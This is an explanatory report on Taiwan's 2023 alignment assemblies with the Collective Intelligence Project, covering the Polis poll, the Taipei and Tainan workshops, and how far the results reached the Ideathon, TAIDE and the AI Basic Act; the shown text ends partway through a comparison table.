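# Taiwan's 2023 Alignment Assemblies with the Collective Intelligence Project

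## How Taiwan joined a project for public input on AI, February to June 2023

In 2023 Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs asked the public how the country should respond to generative AI, software such as ChatGPT that produces text, images or code on request. It ran an online poll in July and one-day workshops in Taipei on 26 August and in Tainan on 2 September. Its partner was the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), a small non-profit that was organising similar consultations with AI companies. Taiwan's case stands out because a national government was asking the questions while its cabinet was drafting a law on AI. Both partners also wrote down what they planned to do with the answers, so anyone can compare those plans with what followed.

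Researchers call the work of making AI systems behave in line with human intentions and values alignment. Much of that work is technical and can progress far without settling whose values count or who decides. Democracy Technologies, an online publication on civic technology, made those two questions central to its report on CIP. CIP's answer was a process it called the alignment assembly, in which members of the public help set the goals, limits or uses of AI.

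The ministry, usually abbreviated as moda, opened in August 2022 with Audrey Tang as its first minister. Tang, whom TIME (2023) described as a civic hacker turned government official, held the post until May 2024.

### CIP's case for asking the public

Divya Siddarth, who had worked in the office of Microsoft's chief technology officer, and Saffron Huang, a former research engineer at Google DeepMind, founded the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP). The Ministry of Digital Affairs (2023) dates the founding to August 2022. CIP launched publicly on 6 February 2023, when the founders and Jasmine Wang published a white paper. In their launch post, the three described CIP as an incubator for new ways of governing transformative technology. The white paper is about a trilemma between progress, safety and participation, in which unchecked capitalism gives up safety for progress, an authoritarian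 technocracy gives up participation for safety, and a stagnant society gives up progress for participation. CIP wanted to develop institutions that could avoid all three outcomes.

CIP made the case for assemblies in *We should all get to decide what to do about AI*, an essay on its website. It argued that, by default, technologists build a technology, investors decide what gets built, regulators steer it away from danger, and everyone else hopes the result serves the public. CIP thought this arrangement would break down with AI, whose uses run from generating music to attacking computer systems. It argued that market incentives among a few firms could not set public goals, that policy was slow and blunt, and that power over the direction of AI lay with AI companies, their chip and cloud computing suppliers, their investors, and policymakers. CIP proposed to collect the public's views and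 take them directly to companies and policymakers, on timelines "closer to months than years". It expected the first attempts to have flaws.

That June, Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023) made a similar complaint in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*. They pointed out that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the psychologist Gary Marcus had both asked the US Congress for a new AI agency without mentioning the public. They proposed a global assembly with authority from the United Nations, and local assemblies to write policy for their own countries, a much bigger plan than CIP's pilots.

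Huang described the method in C/Change's interview *Aligning Technology Development with Public Input*. The organisers begin with a decision they want to influence and ask whether public views would improve it. They then choose whom to ask, what to ask and which tool to use, and bring experts and members of the public together to discuss the results. A harder step is getting the decision-maker to commit to acting on the outcome. Huang thought citizens' assemblies were useful but too slow and expensive for the many smaller decisions companies make.

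That step looked easier in Taiwan than elsewhere because the minister was already part of the project. CIP's essay lists Tang as a member of the alignment assemblies team, alongside Siddarth and Huang. This probably helped the partnership, but it also means that Tang's later accounts of the assemblies come from one of the people who ran them.

### vTaiwan and the Uber case

Tang also had experience with public participation. In 2014 mass protests known as the Sunflower Movement pushed Taiwan's government to look for better ways of listening to the public. According to Participedia, a database of public participation, the minister Jaclyn Tsai went to a hackathon that December and asked for help building a platform where the whole nation could discuss policy. The hackathon was held by g0v (pronounced "gov zero"), a community of volunteer programmers, who then built vTaiwan. The platform collects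 opinions online and combines this with meetings between officials, experts, businesses and citizens. It deals mostly with digital law. MIT Technology Review described Tang as a leading hacker and activist in the movement that vTaiwan came from.

Its best-known case concerned Uber, which in 2015 was letting people without professional licences drive paying passengers, and taxi drivers objected. vTaiwan put the question on Polis, open-source software that lets people submit short statements and vote on one another's, and groups participants by how they voted. Tang described the preparation in *Conversation with OpenAI*, a 2023 transcript from the Ministry of Digital Affairs. The organisers wrote nine opening statements. Three asked about the voter, for instance whether they had ever taken an Uber. Three gave the positions of the transport, finance and economic ministries, which disagreed with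 one another, and three gave those of the taxi union, Uber and the rural transport co-operatives. Tang wanted people who felt outnumbered to find a statement that represented their view.

Officials from several ministries then met in person with Uber's Taipei manager, taxi firms and academics on 27 August 2015 to discuss the results, while almost a hundred people watched online (transcript on archive.tw, 2015). Tang presented six joint recommendations from the poll, including that regulation should be fair and that Uber should pay tax in a way the Taiwanese public found convincing. Tang told the meeting that some of the six contradicted one another. An official from the transport ministry replied that Uber set the fares, dispatched the drivers and handled the payments, and so was running a taxi business in cities that already had too many taxis. Uber's representatives, who were also given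 fifteen minutes to speak, interpreted the poll as support for new rules.

Nesta, a British innovation foundation, lists the ratification of several items on ridesharing rules among vTaiwan's achievements, and TIME reported that the public's recommendations became part of government policy. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with Committee on Generative AI*, Tang said the consensus gave the government the legitimacy to hold Uber to account. Uber joined the taxi system and kept its variable pricing.

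This is a real precedent, and the one people had in mind in 2023, but it depended on conditions that a poll alone does not create. It involved a single dispute with identifiable parties, and the ministries responsible for the rules had to respond to the results in public. The Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, notes that the government can refuse to discuss an issue on vTaiwan, and that the process favours educated people who are comfortable with technology.

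Some descriptions also made the record look larger than it was. Landemore and colleagues wrote that digital participation on "hundreds of polarizing issues", including Uber, had involved half of Taiwan's 23.5 million people. In *vTaiwan*, the Computational Democracy Project, the non-profit behind Polis, puts the size of vTaiwan at more than 200,000 people. It attributes the figure of over half the population to Join, a separate government platform best known for petitions.

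### The first pilot and the others

CIP and Tang tried the method on AI in late March 2023, around the second Summit for Democracy, a meeting of governments convened by the United States. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Minister Audrey Tang Invited to Speak at Global Summit for Democracy* (2023) records that Tang opened one session on 30 March with a recorded video. In the published text, *Summit for Democracy*, Tang called for participation, progress and safety, the three goods in CIP's trilemma, but did not mention assemblies. However, The New York Times' *Can A.I. and Democracy Fix Each Other?* (2023), a column of 5 April, reported that Tang had announced a series of citizen assemblies on AI at the summit. In the same column, Siddarth argued for moving quickly because elites had already split into hostile camps over AI but most of the public had not yet made up its mind, so there was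 still room to build consensus.

The pilot was a Polis poll on the Collective Intelligence Project's (CIP) public web page *Share your views on Generative AI*. Visitors could write statements about AI's effects on democracy and vote anonymously on other people's statements. CIP said it would use the outcome to map the debate and shape later discussions. It hoped the results of those discussions would inform the decisions of AI companies and policymakers. It warned that the poll was not, and could not be, fully representative.

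The statement that most divided voters was that people who talk about AI killing everyone are only adding to the hype and damaging the debate. Tang told OpenAI staff that one group of voters had rejected it and the other had embraced it. Tang considers such a statement useful because both sides can agree to disagree on it and move on to the points they share. In this poll, those included deepfakes and disinformation around elections, which Tang later described as short-term risks that everyone recognised. Tang also said that the summit's leaders and delegates had by and large agreed to put the integrity of information first, though an anonymous poll on an open page cannot show that.

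CIP's roadmap for the year, *Alignment Assemblies*, lists three more pilots besides Taiwan's.

- For OpenAI, in June, about 1,000 Americans chosen to match the population ranked the risks of language models that worried them most; the Citizens Foundation (2023), which makes the survey tool, counts 136 statements in the vote, 44 of them from participants.
- With Anthropic, CIP asked about 1,000 Americans to propose and vote on principles for a chatbot, and the company trained an experimental model on the resulting "constitution".
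- With Creative Commons, which publishes licences for the free reuse of creative work, CIP asked how the foundation should respond when developers train AI on works under those licences.

In each of these, the body that received the answers could act on them without other bodies, by changing a model or its own policy. CIP's question for Taiwan was how moda's Ideathon, a yearly public competition, and government policy more broadly should respond to generative AI. It covered copyright, compensation, discrimination, public services and wider effects on society, which was more than any single ministry could settle.

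### The partnership and its timetable

moda announced on 25 May 2023 that it had become an official partner of CIP. Its stated aim was to help Taiwan build a public consensus on the needs and risks that come with AI. A dialogue called "Democratizing AI Futures" would start in July through the Ideathon, and deliberative workshops would follow in August.

Tang had given an earlier timetable to Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI, and his colleague Arka Dhar, who wanted advice on using Polis for decisions about AI. The ministry's transcript of that talk is undated, but Tang referred to the March summit as past and to June as still to come. The plan then was to hold an online stage in June and a face-to-face stage in July. By the May announcement, each stage had been moved a month later, and the second workshop took place in September. The delay was small, but it left less of the year for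 the results to reach anyone.

Tang also told OpenAI of a plan to invite only people who completed an Ideathon entry to the Polis survey. The Ministry of Digital Affairs had held the first Ideathon in 2022, inviting individuals and teams to imagine Taiwan in 2040. For 2023, Tang planned to have entrants write a news report from 2040 about living with AI, with an image and a three-minute video. Tang expected most of them to use generative AI for the entry, but thought that even this modest effort would lead to better survey statements. Dhar had raised the problem of statement quality after noticing in a small trial that OpenAI's own staff wrote better statements than outsiders did.

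With such a filter, the voters no longer resemble the population. In the same conversation, Tang called random selection the "tried-and-true method" for getting a representative group, but said Taiwan kept it for its most controversial questions because it was expensive.

### What the partners promised

CIP made the stronger promise in its 2023 roadmap, writing that the results of the Taiwan pilot would "directly structure the Ideathon" and that Taiwan's government would have them "incorporated into policy over the next year". The entry is undated, but a year counted from the July poll would end in the summer of 2024. The promise about the Ideathon is also unclear, because Tang planned for the Ideathon to supply the people for the poll.

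moda was more careful. In its announcement of 25 May 2023 it noted that the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet, was drafting a basic law on AI, later known in English as the AI Basic Act. It expected the exercise to provide "important information" to policymakers and technology developers. A ministry can keep a promise of that kind by delivering a report, whether or not anybody changes a line of the law because of it.

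Together the two statements give four tests: whether the results structured the Ideathon, entered Taiwanese policy within about a year, reached the people drafting the AI Basic Act, and reached developers. Tang had told OpenAI that if organisers promise to answer the public's main points and then fail to do so, people conclude that they took part in "a survey for show", and the whole process loses its legitimacy. The transcripts moda published of many of Tang's meetings are good evidence of what Tang said, but showing that a promise was kept also takes evidence of what the recipients did, such as the text of a bill or a developer's own account.

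## The online poll and the two workshops, July to September 2023

The poll ran through July 2023 on polis.tw, a Taiwanese copy of Polis. In *Digital Democracy in the Age of AI*, a keynote for the Finnish innovation fund Sitra, Tang said that the poll set the agenda for the workshops and that the site used outside sign-on services to check that participants were genuine. Minors could vote, and a few days before the Tainan workshop, Tang said that many junior high school students and their teachers had taken part. In the speech *Democratizing AI*, project team member Yen-Lin Huang (2023) described the poll's purpose more narrowly, as collecting the views of people who attended the Ideathon.

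### How Polis turns votes into groups

Participants in a Polis poll see one statement at a time and can agree, disagree or pass, but not reply. *Polis* (Small, Bjorkegren and colleagues, 2021), the developers' account of the method, explains what the software then does with the votes.

It builds a table with a row for each voter and a column for each statement, and enters +1 for agree, −1 for disagree and 0 for pass. According to the organisers' report, *Democratizing AI Futures Deliberative Workshops* (Ministry of Digital Affairs), 403 people had cast 8,591 votes by 1 August, the cut-off for planning the workshops. There were 126 statements, so the table had 50,778 cells. The voters filled roughly 17% of them, casting about 21 votes each.

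Gaps like these are normal, because few people vote on every statement. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) covers 119 Polis polls. The median poll had 332 participants and 128 statements, close to the size of Taiwan's, and collected 32.5 votes per participant. Taiwan's votes per participant would fall in the lowest quarter of those polls.

The software next drops anyone who voted on fewer than seven statements. This probably explains why it placed only 260 of the 403 voters in groups. If so, the other 143 cast at most six votes each, and the 260 voted on an average of at least 29 statements, about a quarter of the total. The software fills each gap with the average vote on that statement. Roughly three-quarters of the entries used to form Taiwan's groups were therefore averages rather than actual votes.

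The table still has 126 dimensions, one for each statement. To draw a map, the software uses principal component analysis, which finds the line along which voters differ most, then a second line, at right angles to the first, that captures as much of the remaining difference as possible. Someone who cast few votes has a row made mostly of averages and lands near the middle. To correct for this, the software multiplies each voter's distance from the centre by the square root of the ratio of all statements to those the person voted on. For someone who voted on 21 of 126, the factor is √6, or about 2.4. Small and colleagues call this correction "somewhat ad hoc".

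A flat map also leaves out most of the variation in votes. In the 2015 Uber poll, the first axis captured 22% of it and the second 6.2%. Grossi (2026) adds in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation* that principal component analysis was not meant for yes-or-no data like Polis votes.

Polis forms the groups by k-means clustering, which assigns each voter to the nearest of several centres, moves each centre to the average position of its members, and repeats. It tries two to five groups and picks the number that makes the groups tightest and best separated. In Taiwan it found three. The organisers described group A as valuing contact between people and expecting AI to change some things, group B as fairly neutral, and group C as optimistic about AI tools.

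These groups are weak evidence of how opinion was divided. Polis always forms at least two, so it can split people who largely agree. It also starts each calculation from the result of the previous one, so the order in which votes arrive can affect the groups. When Gelauff recalculated 112 polls from their final votes alone, the number of groups changed in 42. Grossi points out that some people can also end up in a group whose centre is far from their own views.

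Finally, Polis scores each statement for agreement across groups. For each group it estimates the probability that a member agrees:

P = (1 + number who agreed) / (2 + number who voted)

The score is the product of these estimates for all the groups. If two groups have estimates of 0.9 and a third has 0.2, the score is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2, or about 0.16. A statement with 0.7 in all three groups scores about 0.34. A large majority therefore cannot push a statement to the top if one group rejects it.

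### What the voters agreed on

The table below gives some of the main results. The wording follows the Chinese rather than the English translation in *moda 官網 CIP 資訊*, the Ministry of Digital Affairs' working draft of the web page. N is the number of people who voted on each statement.

| Statement | Agree | Disagree | N |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content should properly label the sources it draws on | 95% | not given | 145 |
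| Questions of intellectual property and legal liability need close study | 94% | not given | 155 |
| Civil servants should receive training when they use AI for their work | 92% | not given | 166 |
| Rules for AI should take account of different cultures, not just one country's view | 88% | not given | 171 |
| I think AI works should have a separate award | 66% | 15% | 48 |
| Things that humans create are more meaningful than things AI creates | 60% | 20% | 163 |
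| Fear of new technology is exaggerated, and people can use it without understanding it | 55% | 34% | 185 |
| AI will take the world from a post-truth era to a no-truth era | 42% | 36% | 183 |
| The government's use of AI in its work is trustworthy | 36% | 35% | 48 |

The organisers tentatively concluded that the majority viewed generative AI positively but saw a need for controls in some areas. They found no serious conflict between the groups.

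The number of people who voted varied a lot between statements. The 95% who wanted sources labelled were about 138 people, or a third of all voters in the poll. On trusting the government, about 17 people voted each way and about 14 passed. That even split is a reasonable prompt for discussion, but it cannot show how far Taiwan as a whole trusts its government with AI.

The statement that AI is a tool and that professionals must make sure their information is authentic received 100% agreement, but from only 27 votes. A single vote against it would have lowered that to 96%. Polis also records authors as agreeing with their own statements, so one of the 27 votes may well have been automatic. The scoring formula adjusts for small numbers of votes. If the 27 votes were spread evenly over the three groups, each group's estimate would be 10/11 and the statement would score 0.75. If the votes on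 labelling sources were also spread evenly, with 46 of 48 people agreeing in each group, that statement would score 0.83 and rank higher despite its lower percentage.

High agreement is also common on Polis. Gelauff found that 82% of statements with at least ten votes from people other than the author drew more agreement than disagreement. This may be partly because the software, when choosing what to show next, favours statements that are new, that separate the groups, or that people agree with. After ten votes, a statement that everyone accepted is 121 times as likely to appear as one that everyone rejected, other things being equal. If polis.tw kept this standard rule, unpopular statements had less chance to gain support. Several of Taiwan's popular statements were also hard to oppose, such as one recommending a positive attitude and learning to use AI well. The calls for source labels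 and staff training are more informative to a policymaker, because someone would have to pay for them or carry them out.

### Errors in the English report

The English page misreports some of these results. It gives disagreement with the statement on trusting the government as 5%, where the Chinese draft has 35%. The Chinese figure must be right, because the statement tops the list of divisive ones, which it could not do with 36% agreeing and only 5% disagreeing. The English page also reverses the statement about human creations, so that 60% of voters appear to believe that things become more meaningful when AI makes them. And it gives 126 as the average number of arguments proposed by each voter, which would come to more than 50,000, while the Chinese draft gives 126 as the total.

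The mistakes were already in the English translation in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' draft, so staff did not introduce them when building the web page. But translation does not explain why, in both languages, a statement about not relying on AI alone for security and judgment has 92% agreement from 157 votes in one list and 89% from 77 votes in another. The statement on training civil servants likewise has 166 votes in one list and 155 in the other.

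### The workshops

moda's Department of Digital Strategy hired the Center for Innovative Democracy and Sustainability at National Chengchi University to run both workshops. The centre had worked on public participation in choosing sites for nuclear waste, among other subjects. Tsung-Tsong Wu, the science minister, attended the Tainan workshop, according to the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Moda Holds Deliberative Workshops to Discuss Development and Ethical Issues*.

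The team drew up six topics from the poll, news coverage and research:

- the government's own use of AI
- regulation and oversight
- telling whether information is reliable
- open data
- intellectual property
- education and human thinking

The poll helped set the agenda. The organisers paid most attention to statements that had divided voters, because the votes could not show why people disagreed.

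Each day began with a short play because the organisers wanted participants to connect the issues with their own lives before discussing them. In one scene, an office worker sees a photo competition that closes in less than ten hours and uses AI to finish an entry in under six. A judge notices, finds that parts of it come from other people's work, and asks the competition's organisers to disqualify it. In another, a pupil writes software that makes a teacher look like the actress Lin Chi-ling, and a classmate uses it to make a picture of the pupil crying. The pupil's parent thinks the picture is bullying and complains to the dean, who is using AI to write official documents.

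Participants then sat at six tables, one for each topic. The organisers planned for ten people at each table: six from interested communities, two experts and two facilitators. They placed experts at tables that matched their fields and assigned the volunteers at random. Excluding facilitators, this plan would make 48 people a day, or 96 over the two days, which is close to the reported total of 95 participants.

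The morning round covered the effects of AI. Participants noted what they liked and disliked about it, then discussed its benefits and problems for individuals, affected communities, society and national government. The prepared questions at the intellectual property table included whether AI could own a copyright and whether training a model on published work breaches creative ethics. The table on the government's own use of AI discussed what would happen to the civil service if senior officials trained an AI that then trained new recruits.

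In the afternoon, participants at each table looked for policy tools to address the morning's problems. The facilitators sorted proposals into laws and rules, strategies and plans, and competitions. They wrote key points on posters so people could return to earlier ideas, then summarised each table's suggestions. This format can produce a list of proposals in a day, but it gives the facilitators a good deal of influence over the wording.

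### What Taipei and Tainan recommended

Participants in Taipei asked whether workers or employers would benefit when AI saved labour. They also worried about companies relying on false information from AI, and about the loss of human warmth and creativity. They mostly recommended consultation and guidance. They said the government should hold regular hearings and workshops and advise companies and users on how to trace where AI content comes from. They also said companies should set up feedback channels and form their own AI review committees or teams similar to fact-checkers.

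Participants in Tainan put more weight on industrial upgrading and formal rules. They advised requiring AI-made works to carry an identification code or a seed code (the number an image generator starts from, which helps others reproduce the image). They also suggested that companies supply databases for the government to keep on file, and wanted more teaching of AI and information skills.

Participants in both cities cared about tracing the origin of content, which had also done well in the poll. The poll statement was that AI content should label the sources it draws on, while the mark proposed in Tainan would show that AI had made the work. A law could require either without the other, and marking a picture as AI-made is much easier than listing everything that influenced it.

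The workshops disagreed most clearly about competitions. Most groups in Taipei saw no need to separate entries made with AI from the rest, as long as entrants described their process or the share of AI in the work. Participants in Tainan thought separate categories were necessary, perhaps based on the proportion of human and AI work. Some groups there proposed categories for prompt writing and for models. The prompt-writing category appears on the English page as "singing groups" because the Chinese slang for prompt writing literally means chanting. Tainan's participants also recognised that categories are pointless if judges cannot tell whether an entrant used AI, and suggested using AI to detect it.

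The online poll was closer to Tainan's position, but only 48 people had voted on a separate award. The organisers gave no vote totals for the workshops. With six tables a day, "most groups" could mean four, so the results don't establish regional differences between Taipei and Tainan. Still, this was the question moda was best placed to act on, because it ran the Ideathon and could change the rules itself.

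### What Talk to the City added

Polis works from people's votes on statements and does not use the statements' meaning. Talk to the City, a tool from the non-profit AI Objectives Institute, groups statements by what they mean. In the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *Conversation with AI Objectives Institute*, the institute's Deger Turan showed officials how it works. A language model extracts the separate arguments from a text, and the software turns each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The software then groups arguments with similar numbers, and the model writes a label for each group that describes its theme and how it differs from the others.

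For Taiwan's poll, the tool produced an interactive map on which each dot was an opinion. Tang told Sitra's audience that it also provided summaries and translation. Visitors could chat with a cluster of opinions, which Yen-Lin Huang called a "virtual collective opinion leader". A language model used the comments in that cluster to produce the replies.

This makes a long list of statements easier to explore, particularly for people who do not read Chinese. It does not add evidence about what the public thinks, and the chat can attribute to participants things they did not say. Turan asked himself whether the AI would represent a community accurately and answered, "Not necessarily. Probably not." He thought it was more useful for research, such as finding where two clusters disagree.

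It also left out much of the face-to-face discussion. Tang has described talking to an "avatar" of the participants and deliberating with the record of both the online and offline conversations. But in the meeting with the institute, Tang said there had been no way to import the workshop videos. People still did much of the transcribing and summarizing, and Tang thought the transcripts and summaries lost some nuance, such as sarcasm.

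### Whom the results represented

Most workshop participants had entered the Ideathon and volunteered to come. The rest were experts the organisers had invited. Tang also said the team invited people who had raised good points online. Of the 95 participants, 61.1% were men. About 40% were between 18 and 29, and about 13% were 50 or older. Over 60% worked in digital technology or design. 41.9% worked for schools or government think tanks, 40.9% for companies or civil society groups, and 17.2% for government.

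The organisers acknowledged much of this in the Ministry of Digital Affairs' report. They wrote that participants came from specific groups, that designers were heavily represented, and that people did not necessarily understand the topic at their table. They recruited this way because one purpose of the workshops was to decide how the Ideathon should change its entry rules now that people could use generative AI, and it made sense to ask the entrants about that.

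In the same report, however, they claimed that the participants represented the people and reflected professional opinion from all parts of society, and that this was enough to make the results a "legitimate foundation" for national governance. The evidence does not support these claims. Competition entrants can say a lot about competition rules, but questions about jobs, schools and copyright affect many people who were barely present, such as older workers. The online poll does not make up for their absence, because its sign-on check could help keep out fake accounts but could not make the voters resemble the population.

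The recommendations may still be sound. A proposal to label AI-made work can be sensible whoever suggests it, and people who use these tools may notice problems that others miss. But the workshops could not provide evidence that the wider public would reach the same conclusions after a day of discussion.

The organisers also thought they had tried to cover too much. They advised choosing a single topic, occupation or industry next time and going deeper. They thought that addressing the problems of AI requires people who have used, trained or worked with it, and that general agreement among citizens is not enough. Tang argued almost the opposite in the Sitra keynote, saying that experts cannot foresee every use or effect of AI and that its governance should be democratic, not technocratic.

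The two positions are compatible if experience includes being affected by AI. A translator losing work to AI and a parent whose child depends on it for homework both have direct knowledge of it. Recruiting through the Ideathon was unlikely to reach many such people. The organisers suggested that future events hold separate sessions for invited guests and volunteers, and use more systematic sampling where representation mattered. moda used random selection for its larger assembly in 2024.

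## Where the results went, from autumn 2023 to 2026

The organisers doubted that it would be easy to trace what became of the results. In their report for the Ministry of Digital Affairs (moda), they wrote that people who give their time to a workshop tend to expect someone to adopt their advice. But only civil servants with the right powers can carry it out, most policies take a long time, and participants rarely manage to follow what happens afterwards. They concluded that no one could guarantee that such an exercise would affect policy. They suggested staying in touch with the invited participants who knew most about AI, but this would have kept moda informed, not the participants.

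This was much more cautious than CIP's promise that the results would structure the Ideathon and enter policy within a year. Between them, CIP and Taiwanese officials named four places where the results were going or had already gone: the next Ideathon, a Taiwanese language model, the government's use of generative AI, and the AI Basic Act.

### The 2024 Ideathon

moda had meant the workshops to help revise the Ideathon's entry rules, but they gave conflicting advice. Most groups in Taipei wanted a single competition in which entrants disclosed how they had used AI, while participants in Tainan wanted separate categories.

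The third Ideathon opened in spring 2024 with the theme "WeWe Futures: 2040 Extended Intelligence", which invited people to imagine humans and AI living and working together. In the launch announcement from the Ministry of Digital Affairs (2024), Tang recalled the partnership with CIP and the public deliberations, and the ministry presented the competition as building on them. Although the ministry was responsible for both the assemblies and the theme, this public link doesn't show that the assemblies led it to choose the theme. The two earlier Ideathons had also been about life in 2040, and by 2024 AI was an obvious subject for a digital ministry.

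The entry rules are better evidence, because the workshops had discussed them directly. Under the Ministry of Digital Affairs' *第三屆點子松徵件辦法* (2024), entrants submitted a title and up to 500 Chinese characters of text, and could add one file and a video of up to three minutes. In the first two rounds, judges gave up to 20 points each for innovation and for combining different fields, and up to 30 each for benefit to society and future impact. Entries had to be original and respect other people's intellectual property. The published rules did not require entrants to disclose the use of AI and had no separate categories for work made with it, though the online registration form may have included a question about AI.

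The outcome on categories matches the view in Taipei, but moda would have reached it by changing nothing, and it left out the disclosure that most Taipei groups had asked for in return. The change in format may have been an indirect response to generative AI. Tang's plan for 2023 called for an image and a video, which AI can make look impressive, while the 2024 rules made both optional and put the idea first. Neither the rules nor the launch announcement gives AI as the reason for the change.

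There were practical arguments against disclosure too. The Ministry of Digital Affairs' *The 3rd Ideathon Awards Ceremony Showcases a Vision for Extended Intelligence* reports over 3,000 entries, 59.7% more than the year before. Checking what each entrant wrote about AI would have taken a lot of work, and people in Tainan had already doubted whether judges could detect AI use.

### TAIDE and a constitution from the public

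The most ambitious claim about the results came from Tang, who said that the public had helped write the constitution of TAIDE, the Trustworthy AI Dialogue Engine. The constitution is the list of principles used to train the model. Taiwan's National Science and Technology Council started the project in April 2023 to build a language model that handled traditional Chinese and Taiwanese culture better than foreign models did.

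Lecture slides from BBCLab NYCU, a university laboratory in Taiwan, divide constitutional training into two steps. The model first looks for problems in its own answer, then revises it according to written principles. Developers can train the model on the revised answers so that it gives similar ones without being prompted to revise. Anthropic, which introduced the method in 2022, added a stage in which a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. The company used those choices to train a second model to score answers, then trained the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

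For example, most groups at the Taipei workshop thought AI could act as a judge or coach, but wanted people to keep a share in the decision. A developer might turn this into the principle that the model should help a judge without choosing the winner. If asked to pick the best of three photographs, the model might first name one. It would then criticise that answer for making the decision alone, and rewrite it as a list of each photograph's strengths and weaknesses.

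Much of what the workshops produced would be harder to use, because a chatbot cannot hold regular public hearings or form a review committee inside a company. Someone would have had to decide which parts of the discussion were about how a model should behave and then write principles from them, and those choices could matter as much as the discussion.

In one talk, Tang explained that a long transcript of what participants had agreed on could train a model to behave as they wished. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript of the meeting with the AI Objectives Institute, Tang said "we're now using the transcript" of the workshop videos to align TAIDE in this way. Deger Turan asked whether this meant Anthropic's method, and Tang answered that it was "the people's AI". In 2024, Tang said the assemblies had co-created constitutional documents for TAIDE's training and that people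 could already download the pilot model.

In another talk, Tang said that people in Taipei and Tainan had very different expectations of AI's role in the community, and that TAIDE had been tuned to the hopes and fears of both. A single model has to answer users in both cities, so it is unclear how the training handled these differences. Tang elsewhere spoke of merging different viewpoints into "bridge-making narratives" that could then be used to tune a model. That might work, but without the resulting principles nobody can see which differences the merging preserved.

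TAIDE's own publications offer little support. Its page on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 12 models and two datasets, "taide-bench" and "TAIDE-14-tasks". Neither dataset's name suggests a constitution. TAIDE's *Key Research and Development Activities Timeline* runs from April 2023 to February 2026 and has no entry for the assemblies, even though it includes more than new models. It lists a workshop for central ministries in October 2023 and a campaign to collect data from teachers in February 2024.

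Descriptions of the training are easier to reconcile with Tang's account. Featherless' *Llama3-TAIDE-LX-8B-Chat-Alpha1* (2024), a hosting company's summary of one version, describes further training on 43 billion tokens (pieces of words) of traditional Chinese, followed by instruction tuning for office tasks and conversation. The instruction tuning could have included answers revised under a constitution. TAIDE also used the heading "Taiwan value alignment" in slides from after the first public release in April 2024, so the developers had some interest in values, but the heading does not show whose values they used or how they collected them.

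The workshop results could have reached the developers through at least one person, Tsung-Tsong Wu, who attended the Tainan workshop and whose council was responsible for TAIDE. However, the Control Yuan, the branch of government that investigates public bodies, found in its inquiry report, *調查報告*, that the council and moda coordinated poorly that same summer. After a meeting on 9 August 2023, 17 days before the Taipei workshop, moda gave the TAIDE team about 1,692 datasets. The team used none of them, the council gave moda little feedback, and moda did not know what had happened to the data. The team may have treated workshop transcripts differently, since they are a different kind of material, but this is a good reason not to assume that TAIDE used something just because moda handed it over.

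A before-and-after test would help to settle the matter. In the experiment with CIP, Anthropic compared a model trained on the public's principles with one trained on the company's own. According to the Ministry of Digital Affairs transcript, Tang told the Committee on Generative AI that the two were equally capable and that the public's version did better on fairness. No public record is known of a similar comparison for TAIDE, or of the principles themselves. The results the science council gave the Control Yuan covered five tasks: writing articles, writing letters, summarising, and translating in each direction between Chinese and English. Good scores on these tasks would not show whether the model was trained on a constitution, or which one.

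Even if public principles shaped the pilot, they may not have reached later versions. The team moved from Meta's Llama 2 to Llama 3 and then to Google's Gemma 3, and each new base model would have needed the constitutional training again. In April 2024, the team trained and tested the Llama 3 version in four days. The February 2026 update added high-quality Taiwanese data to improve the model's knowledge of local culture, geography and history, which is useful but different from training it to follow rules the public chose.

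So far, Tang's statements are the only evidence that the workshops were used in TAIDE. They are consistent and specific enough to make some use of the transcripts plausible, but Tang ran the ministry that held the workshops, and another body trained the model.

### The government's own use of generative AI

Tang also credited the public with influencing how the government used AI. Tang said officials discovered after the Ideathon that people expected the public sector to take "a pioneering role" in using generative AI. The government could then show others how to correct bias and protect private information, partly by running models on its own equipment.

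The published poll gives this only mixed support. Voters wanted training for civil servants who used AI. Of the 165 people who voted on another statement, 87% agreed that AI could reduce civil servants' workload but that the government had to consider how to prevent leaks of confidential information. But voters split almost evenly on whether to trust the government's use of AI. The results do not contradict Tang, since people can want their government to lead without trusting it yet, but they make it hard to say that the poll showed a demand for leadership. Tang may have been thinking of the competition entries instead.

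The cabinet's guidelines on generative AI for government agencies, which the science council drafted, are the obvious place to look for an effect. The cabinet approved a draft on 31 August 2023, five days after the Taipei workshop and two days before the one in Tainan, and issued the final version on 3 October. Only the Taipei workshop could have influenced the draft, and it almost certainly came too late, since the council would have had just five days to write the text and bring it to the cabinet.

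The July poll came early enough to influence the guidelines, and both workshops came early enough to influence changes between the draft and the final version, but no known document credits the poll or the workshops. By late 2023 Tang was telling the Committee on Generative AI that the guidelines favoured running models locally, and that officials avoided cloud services such as OpenAI's when handling personal data or drafting confidential material. This fits the voters' concern about leaks, but a government has its own reasons to protect its secrets and would probably have written similar rules without a poll.

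Some of the confusion comes from Tang presenting these projects so closely together. When sharing a draft of the guidelines in another conversation, Tang described a two-part Taiwanese strategy in which the science ministry built TAIDE and the digital ministry worked on testing AI and involving the public. The two parts could belong to the same strategy without either having shaped the other.

### The AI Basic Act

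The Act took much longer than people expected in 2023. In May that year, moda announced that the cabinet was already drafting it. Jia-Wei Cui, discussing vTaiwan's plans in a later conversation about Talk to the City, still expected a draft by the end of the year. The council published one on 15 July 2024, almost exactly a year after the poll and two months after Tang left office. Public consultation closed on 13 September, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation.

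moda took over the bill in 2025, and the legislature held hearings on it from that April. It passed the Act on 23 December 2025, and the law took effect on 14 January 2026. Even on a generous reading, the results had reached a draft rather than a policy by the time CIP's year was over.

Several parts of the final text, published in the Office of the President's *人工智慧基本法* (2026), resemble views from the assemblies.

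| View in the 2023 poll or workshops | Provision in the Act | How they differ |
|---|---|---|
| AI content should label its sources (poll), and AI-made work should carry a mark (Tainan) | Article 4: AI output should have appropriate disclosure or labelling | The Act states a general principle and does not specify sources or a mark |
| Civil servants should receive training when they use AI (poll) | Article 7: the government should keep promoting education in AI and ethics, including in public agencies | Training is not a condition for using AI |
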